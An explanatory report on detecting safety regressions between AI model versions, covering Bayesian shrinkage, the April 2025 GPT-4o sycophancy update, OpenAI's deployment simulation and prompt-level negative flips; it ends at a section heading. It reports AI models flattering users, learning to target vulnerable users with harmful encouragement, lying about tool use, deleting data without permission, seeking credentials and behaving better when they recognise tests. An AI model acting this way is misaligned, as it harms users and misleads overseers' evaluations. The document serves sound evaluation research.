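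When Luettgau and colleagues compare two language models, they give each one its own domain effects. But their statistical model pulls the estimate for each domain toward that language model's average. With σ at 0.1, it would estimate that unsafe responses on extremism rose from 2.0 to 2.1 percent.

A weaker prior leaves much more of the regression visible. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts scores on new benchmarks from earlier results, but gives those results the weight of only two observations. With the old extremism rate of 2 percent as the prior mean, its formula gives (2 × 0.02 + 10)/(2 + 100), or 9.8 percent.

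The test results often cannot show which σ is right. In a simulated study of AI graders, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimated the variance in severity among three models at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A developer with only a few domains would face similar uncertainty, and the prior would largely determine the estimate of σ.

### Do safety domains change together?

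Strong shrinkage would be reasonable if updates changed all safety domains by similar amounts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests in ten languages. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too, and a single factor explained much of the variation between models. The pattern was weaker in a second dataset. It also describes differences between models rather than the effects of updates, so an update could still damage one domain of a model that used to refuse consistently.

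In the same study, Zhang and colleagues included a model-by-language interaction. Without it, they would have had to assume the same safety ranking of languages for every model, even though the rankings differed. Earlier research suggested that models are less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These included all 16 versions of Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of English requests and 12.3 percent of Bengali ones.

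Large differences of this kind also occur in capability tests. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares Phi and DeepSeek, two models with similar overall accuracy. Phi scored 92.0 percent on an adjective-ordering task and DeepSeek scored 56.0 percent, but on a geometric shapes task Phi scored 21.6 percent and DeepSeek scored 55.6 percent.

One compromise is to pool only related domains. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* shares information between two coding benchmarks but not between coding and law, on the grounds that failures in one reveal little about the other. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a hierarchy of categories to decide which domains share the most information. Smoothing improved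 on separate estimates in both of their datasets, but they warn that a wrong assumption about how domains are related does the most damage in the smallest domains. A developer could group extremism with hate, for example, but would need a reason to expect a model update to affect both.

### What HiBayES and NIST advise

Luettgau and colleagues recommend "mildly informative" priors that the data can easily overturn. They want evaluators to state their priors openly so that others can criticise them, and to simulate data from those priors to check that the results are sensible. This is good advice, but their own priors for σ are too tight for a small safety test. HiBayES's *Statistical Models*, part of the guide to AISI's software, offers another set of priors for cases where the standard ones are "too informative".

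Luettgau and colleagues choose between models using WAIC, a measure of how well each model would predict new data. The sample configuration in HiBayES's *Getting Started* fits a model with and without an interaction to find out which is better. This is useful, but an overall comparison can miss a problem in one domain. In the ten-domain example, adding the interaction improves the fit by 9.2 units on the scale used by AIC, a simpler relative of WAIC. The penalty for the nine extra parameters is 18 units, so a developer using AIC would choose the simpler model, which hides the regression. Adding an effect for extremism alone would improve the fit by the same amount with a penalty of only 2 units, but the developer would have to test each domain this way and allow for having made ten comparisons.

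Developers may also drop the interaction for technical reasons. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, planned to report a model without interactions as its main result if the model with them failed to converge, meaning that the software could not find a stable solution, though it also planned to test the interaction separately. A safety team facing this problem could use the raw counts for each domain instead.

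HiBayES's rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform the same if one's 95 percent interval lies inside the other's. Suppose the old version gave 20 unsafe responses in 1,000, and the new one gave 1 in 20. With flat priors, the intervals are about 1 to 3 percent and 0.3 to 21 percent. Under this rule, the two versions would count as equivalent, even though the new one could produce unsafe responses several times as often.

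NIST mainly advises evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions of their statistical model. It notes that GLMMs provide some ways to check these assumptions, and that these checks can also expose faulty questions.

Luettgau and colleagues do not discuss what happens to a domain that truly differs from the rest. Their closest example is GAIA, where most tasks were either always or never solved, and a model that allowed for this fitted better. HiBayES's *Checkers* lists checks of whether the software has converged and how well the model predicts the data, but no check for an outlying domain. One check plots the observed results against the model's predictions, which might hint at one. In the example, though, the model without an interaction would predict ten or more unsafe responses on extremism about 7 percent of the time, so the plot would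 not look very unusual.

### Planting a regression

A developer can check whether its statistical model would detect a regression by simulating one. It tests an unchanged AI model twice, then relabels randomly chosen safe responses in one domain of the second run as unsafe until the unsafe rate there reaches a chosen level, such as 10 percent. It then runs its usual analysis and records whether this flags a regression. Repeating the process a few hundred times for each domain, with fresh random samples of the results, estimates the power of the whole procedure, including the shrinkage. Repeating it without the relabelling estimates the false-alarm rate.

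Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated data. They made some prompts harder or easier in particular languages, by amounts based on their real results, and checked whether their method detected the changes. It flagged only 32 to 40 percent of the altered prompts, so a prompt with no flag may still behave differently across languages. It also flagged about 11 percent of the unaltered prompts. The researchers point out that a typical simulated difference was 0.46 on the log-odds scale, just below the 0.5 they required before flagging a prompt, so larger differences would be easier to find.

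The method needs a set of reference prompts that are equally hard in every language. In the simulation, it chose these prompts less well than random selection would have when half of all prompts became harder and none became easier. A developer should therefore plant broad declines as well as narrow ones.

### The probability that a domain got worse

Developers can also report a more useful result than a single shrunk score. For each domain, a Bayesian model can calculate:

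P( new unsafe rate − old unsafe rate > margin, given the data )

For extremism in the ten-domain example, this probability is about 96 percent with a margin of 2 percentage points and a flat prior on each rate. It is roughly 13 percent when the model includes the version-by-domain effect with σ fixed at 0.1. Both calculations use the same responses, so the difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

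A developer should therefore calculate the probability under several reasonable priors and publish the range. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* takes this approach, reporting upper and lower limits over a set of priors. A range as wide as 13 to 96 percent would show that 100 prompts are too few to draw a conclusion.

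## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: a behaviour no test measured

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledges that this behaviour can be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

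OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

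The previous version was a poor baseline too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that this version dated from late March and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases.

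### What each check could see

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to user trials |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Favourable |
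| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after spending time with the model | Some testers felt something was slightly off |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidates for the April update this way, and that users preferred the responses of the one it released, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

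None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The offline evaluations covered personality, but OpenAI concedes that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. An evaluation can therefore include a domain without testing the behaviour that goes wrong in it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered users trying to cause harm, but sycophancy put the users themselves at risk. As with any untested domain, adding more prompts of the same kinds would not have exposed the problem.

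Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the untested behaviour before the release and could have written a test for it.

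### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

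An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w, the total is:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

The frank response scores 0.2 − 0.6w higher than the flattering one, where w is the weight of user feedback, so training favours it when w is below one-third. Suppose two separate changes each add 0.2 to w, starting from zero. Either change alone leaves the frank response ahead by 0.08, but both together put the flattering response ahead by 0.04.

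OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them into one model, and it reports that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The real changes were more varied than those in the example, and included better use of memory and fresher data. The combined model went through the release checks, but none of them measured sycophancy.

### How average approval can rise while some users are harmed

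Suppose users approve of 70 percent of the old version's responses. The new version raises approval by 3 points for most users but harms a small share, h, whose approval falls by 60 points. Let h be 0.15 percent, the share of users in whom OpenAI later found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

change in average approval = (1 − h) × 3 − h × 60 = 0.9985 × 3 − 0.0015 × 60 = 2.9 points

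The harm lowers the average by only about 0.1 points. The harmed group would have to make up 4.8 percent of users to cancel the gain. But 0.15 percent of 500 million users is 750,000 people.

A larger A/B test would only make OpenAI more certain that approval had risen. With one rating per user, going from 10,000 users per version to a million would reduce the standard error of the change in approval from about 0.6 points to about 0.06. The larger test would include about 1,500 harmed users instead of 15, but nobody would know which ones they were.

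The example also assumes that harmed users disapprove. A user whose delusion the chatbot encourages may enjoy the conversation and rate it highly. If approval in the harmed group rose by 10 points instead of falling by 60, the average would rise by 3.01 points, and the harm would look like a small improvement. Ratings come too early to reflect harm that develops over weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

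Counting how often users return has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use a chatbot more, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. Either way, a rise in daily use is poor evidence that an update is good for people.

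### When the model flatters only some users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model on user approval can teach it to encourage harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users described a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage these users.

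In another experiment, only a small minority of users rewarded harmful advice. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour in their conversations, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The users were simulated and the hints about them were fairly obvious, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But it suggests that a sycophancy test needs prompts from people who seem vulnerable. A random sample of 1,000 simulated users would include only about 20 from the targeted group,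 and a benchmark whose prompts give no personal background might include none.

### How much a tester's impression is worth

OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and now says that decision was wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

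OpenAI had some reason to hesitate over testers' hands-on impressions, which are also small, noisy samples. Each tester sees few conversations, colleagues influence one another, and some people dislike any change in tone.

The small sample matters less when a fault is common. A tester who has 20 conversations with a model is almost certain to see flattery that occurs in 30 percent of conversations, but has only a 2 percent chance of seeing flattery that occurs in one in 1,000. Users noticed the April fault within two days, so it was probably common enough for a few testers to find. They would have been much less likely to notice manipulation that affected only a small minority of users.

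The value of a warning also depends on how often testers object to harmless updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones. The probability that an update is bad, given an objection, is then:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%

If testers objected to only 5 percent of good updates, the figure would be 64 percent. OpenAI could estimate these rates by recording its testers' verdicts before each release and later checking whether they were right. It can't estimate them from the April case alone, because updates that testers disliked but that turned out fine seldom make the news.

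Even at a 23 percent probability, waiting is the better choice if releasing a bad update does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as delaying a good one. With hundreds of millions of users, it could easily do more than that.

During the delay, the developer can test the impression. Ten testers could each compare responses from both versions, without knowing which is which, and decide which version flatters more. If nine chose the new one, the p-value would be 0.021, using the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's test. The question has to be about flattery, because asking which version they prefer could repeat the fault of the A/B test.

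The developer could also write 100 prompts in which users describe bad ideas. These would have been more useful than a million ratings because they test for undeserved praise directly. If the share of responses with undeserved praise rose from 5 to 30 percent, Fisher's exact test would detect the rise more than 99 percent of the time.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches when proxy measurements or qualitative signals indicate a problem, even if A/B test results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions before release.

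OpenAI published sycophancy scores three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

The trials are stronger evidence than the test scores, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the test scores, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The card also has no score for the withdrawn April update, an unusually well-documented regression. OpenAI could run its new test on that version and its predecessor to check whether the test would have caught the fault.

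A single sycophancy score can also hide differences between subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer. A test with only one message per conversation would miss this effect.

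OpenAI has since added tests for related behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, introduces a set of prompts on emotional reliance, and later cards add long simulated conversations. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy, though the emotional-reliance tests probably cover part of the problem. OpenAI now replays past conversations with new models, which can reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for.

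In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a significant regression in simulated conversations about self-harm, where three times as many messages broke the policy as with the model it replaced. As with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI pointed to trials with real users. These trials were better evidence than it had in April 2025, because they measured harmful responses and not just approval. But OpenAI again gave more weight to a favourable trial than to a warning from another test.

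It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to let qualitative signals block a release. System cards describe models OpenAI has released, so a version it held back because testers disliked it would probably never appear in one.

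## OpenAI's deployment simulation: replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation has a new model respond to real conversations that users had with an older one, to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. OpenAI tried early versions on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its researchers published a full evaluation in June 2026. The method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what might go wrong, so it could in principle catch faults like the flattery in the GPT-4o update. But safety regressions can hide in narrow domains, and users seldom talk about some of these, so even a large sample of conversations may contain few relevant ones.

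### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
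4. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each answer for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader checks real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and replayed conversations look less like tests than purpose-written prompts do. GPT-5.2, used as a detector, classified 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and 99 to 100 percent of traditional tests as evaluations.

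The sample leaves out ChatGPT business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The new model writes only one answer per conversation, and all the earlier answers come from the old model, so a fault that builds up over many messages may not appear. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

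### Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 was the starting point, and they made forecasts for the three models that followed. They tracked 20 categories, made up of 11 domains of disallowed content, such as hate and self-harm, and nine behaviours, such as lying about tool use. They fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results, and made the other forecasts in retrospect.

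OpenAI first tested whether deployment simulation could predict which problems would become more or less common. For nine of the domains, OpenAI's system cards also report scores on the challenging prompts. Across the three forecasts, the real rate in these domains changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while scores on the challenging prompts did so in 7.

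Extremism accounts for much of that lead. None of the four models gave an unsafe response to the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change in all three comparisons. The simulation got all three right, but its published rates match counts of only one to three unsafe responses in about 200,000, so each correct prediction seems to have depended on a difference of one response. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Even with extremism included, the simulation was right and the challenging prompts wrong in only five cases, and the reverse in none, which gives a p-value of 0.063 on McNemar's test.

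The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number was 10. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
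|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and no simpler method would have predicted that the rate would triple. The last two rows are missed regressions. Neither category has a challenging-prompt score in this comparison, so the 12 out of 13 figure excludes them.

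Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was also more accurate than forecasts based on challenging prompts in 6 of 9 domains (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

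The simulation looks better in the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, where it was more accurate than assuming no change in eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. But a developer looking for regressions cares most about large changes, and assuming no change can never warn of a regression, even though it may be accurate on average.

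### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it before users encountered it.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast suggested a large improvement over GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

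To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any consistent gap between the two rates had to come from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

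### The GPT-5.6 forecasts

In July, OpenAI used deployment simulation in its card for GPT-5.6. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both respond to past GPT-5.5 conversations, then compared the two simulations. Simulation errors that affect both models equally largely cancel out in this comparison.

Replaying conversations also avoids a problem with live data, where a rise after a release may not be caused by the new model. When Williams and colleagues followed each model over time, the typical category varied more from week to week than from one release to the next. Some of that variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments.

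OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It tested each domain with Fisher's exact test at the 10 percent level, without correcting for the number of tests, and found two significant changes. Unsafe sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, which is about 200 more unsafe responses per million turns before any filters. Harmful responses about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI calls the relative rise in unsafe sexual content notable but concludes that the rate is still low and the model's overall risk has not materially changed.

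On the challenging prompts in the same card, by contrast, the score for sexual content barely changed between the two models, while the gore score fell by 9 points. The simulation did not confirm this drop, possibly because it had too few cases. About 14 in 100,000 real GPT-5.4 turns broke the gore policy. The 9-point drop corresponds to a 46 percent increase in unsafe responses. If the rate in ordinary traffic rose by the same proportion, a simulation of 100,000 conversations would show about 20 unsafe responses instead of 14, a difference with a p-value of about 0.4.

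OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for the previous model because it had changed the simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 card to fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. Instead, it checked the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

### A looser threshold for a first search

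Testing at the 10 percent level makes sense when the aim is to find possible regressions rather than prove them. Suppose each simulation contains 100,000 conversations, and the old model gives 50 unsafe responses and the new one 70, matching the rates for sexual content. The p-value is about 0.08, so the rise is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. If the true rates were 0.05 and 0.07 percent, the looser threshold would raise the test's power from about 40 percent to just over 50 percent.

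The drawback is more false alarms. If nothing had changed in any of the 11 domains, the developer could still expect about one significant result, and the chance of at least one false rise would be up to 43 percent. The reported rise in sexual content could therefore be noise.

A false alarm at this stage only leads to another simulation, whereas a missed regression reaches users. After an alarm, the developer can replay a larger batch of new conversations and check only the domains that triggered it. With 400,000 conversations per model, this second test would confirm a real rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent about 97 percent of the time, and would wrongly confirm no more than 5 percent of false rises. Without a second test, the looser threshold mostly produces alarms that a developer can mention and then dismiss.

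### Simulated coding tasks

OpenAI also simulates its own employees' use of coding agents. This is harder because an agent runs commands and changes files, so an unreleased model could damage live systems. Another language model therefore simulates the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it was at the time.

In July, OpenAI found in simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. It saw increases of similar size when it monitored actual internal use, which is good evidence that the simulation had detected a real regression.

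In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference with a p-value of about 0.0002. Less severe flags also fell overall, from 19.5 percent of tasks with Sol to 13.6 percent with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common.

Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra may therefore have behaved better than it would in real use. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

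### A topic in one of every 10,000 conversations

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about extremism. A simulation of 200,000 conversations would include about 20 of them, no more than the smallest test had in the earlier ten-domain example. The table shows what larger simulations could detect with Fisher's exact test at the 5 percent level.

| Conversations replayed with each model | Expected number on the topic | Smallest rise detectable with 80% power |
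|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | from 2% to about 63% |
| 200,000 | 20 | from 2% to about 37% |
| 700,000 | 70 | from 2% to about 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | from 2% to about 12.6% |

Detecting the rise from 2 to 10 percent in the earlier example would take about 1.6 million conversations per model, more than Williams and colleagues analysed for all four releases together.

These figures assume that the developer analyses the conversations about extremism separately. The rise from 2 to 10 percent would add only 0.8 unsafe responses per 100,000 conversations to the overall unsafe rate. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

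The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any new fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample. With 700,000 conversations, they can then rule out new faults that affect more than about 0.003 percent of conversations. A fault that occurs only in conversations about extremism would have to affect 29 percent of them to reach that rate.

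### Oversampling rare topics

A developer can get more evidence about a rare topic by stratified sampling, which divides the conversations into groups and samples each group separately. A classifier first searches past traffic for conversations about extremism. The developer then replays far more of them than a random sample would contain and corrects for this when estimating the overall rate:

overall rate = topic's share of traffic × unsafe rate on the topic + other traffic's share × unsafe rate elsewhere

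Suppose the developer replays 1,000 conversations about extremism and 199,000 others, and each group produces 100 unsafe responses.

| | Share of traffic | Conversations replayed | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 199,000 | 100 | 0.050% |

Dividing 200 unsafe responses by 200,000 conversations would give an overall rate of 0.1 percent, about twice the correct rate of 0.051 percent given by the formula. The formula in effect counts each extremism conversation as one-fiftieth of a conversation, because the sample contains 50 times as many of them as ordinary traffic would.

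The estimate for extremism becomes much more precise. With 1,000 conversations on the topic, the smallest detectable rise is from 2 percent to about 4.3 percent. The estimate for everything else loses little precision, because it loses less than 1 percent of its conversations. A developer who only wants to know whether extremism got worse can compare the two models within that group without the weights.

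The main difficulty is finding the conversations. Collecting 1,000 would mean searching about 10 million, and a classifier may recognise only the obvious ones. For example, a model could get worse at handling coded extremist language while its score on the conversations the classifier found stayed the same. The missed conversations still belong to the other group, so the overall estimate remains correct on average, but that group contains too few of them to reveal the regression.

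An ordinary simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. To estimate such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions use stratified sampling that oversamples conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, whatever the topic. Oversampling cannot help with failures that depend on a new ability or tool that no past conversation uses. Developers still need red-teaming and purpose-written tests for those.

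### Outside audits with WildChat

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

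Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given problem 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outsider could use them to get a rough picture of which problems are common, but they are too inaccurate to confirm a change like the 40 percent rise in sexual content.

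Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models. The errors for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

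Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge misaligned behaviour. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for those categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most.

WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can run the same conversations through models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned behaviour. Anthropic researchers had also assessed 11 of these models with artificial conversations, and the two studies ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI grader may be biased towards OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI grader produced nearly the same order. They also suspect that everyday faults may largely determine both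 rankings.

WildChat's size limits its use for a narrow domain more than its age does. A topic that makes up one in 10,000 conversations would appear about once in the 10,000 used for that ranking and about 100 times in the whole collection. A sensitive topic might appear even less often, because people who knew their conversations would be published may have avoided it.

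## Comparing two model versions prompt by prompt

Testing every domain on a list does not show whether a new model version has regressed in domains that are not on it. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) note in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that even a formal statistical guarantee does not cover unlisted domains. To look for a regression in one, a developer can give both versions the same prompts, find the prompts on which the new version does worse, and check what those prompts have in common.

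### Negative flips

A negative flip is a prompt that the old version handled well and the new one does not. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) counted negative flips in several small language models by training the old and new versions of each model for the same tasks and comparing their answers. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy barely changed between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 10.27 percent of the questions were negative flips. The rest of the table can be calculated from that figure and the two accuracies.

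| | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 right | 62.47% | 10.27% | 72.74% |
| Llama 1 wrong | 10.44% | 16.82% | 27.26% |
| Total | 72.91% | 27.09% | 100% |

About one answer in ten got worse and about one in ten got better, so accuracy rose by only 0.17 points. Some papers report a higher negative flip rate for the same data because they divide by the number of questions the old model answered correctly instead of by all questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this definition, which would give 14.1 percent here.

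Large improvements leave less room for negative flips. When accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 32 percent with Phi 1 to 70 percent with Phi 1.5, only 2.5 percent of questions were negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues also reduced negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 to 6.1 percent by training the new model to imitate the old one wherever the new one would otherwise predict the wrong word. Accuracy also rose to 80 percent, which probably explains part of the reduction.

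McNemar's test would find no difference between the two Llama models, because it only checks whether one direction has more flips than the other. Safety also depends on which domains the flips are in. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts has 100 flips in each direction. If both kinds are spread evenly over ten domains, the model hasn't become less safe in any of them. But if 60 of the negative flips and only five of the positive ones are about extremism, the model has become much less safe in that domain.

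A large improvement can also hide a few new failures. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports safety tests of coding agents in which each combination of a task and the software that operates the agent was run four times. Of 719 combinations, 227 had at least one compromise with Claude Opus 4.6 and none with Claude Opus 4.8, while seven had none with 4.6 and at least one with 4.8. A developer should look at those seven, but four runs are too few to establish that the old model was safe on them.

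### Regressions hidden in upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

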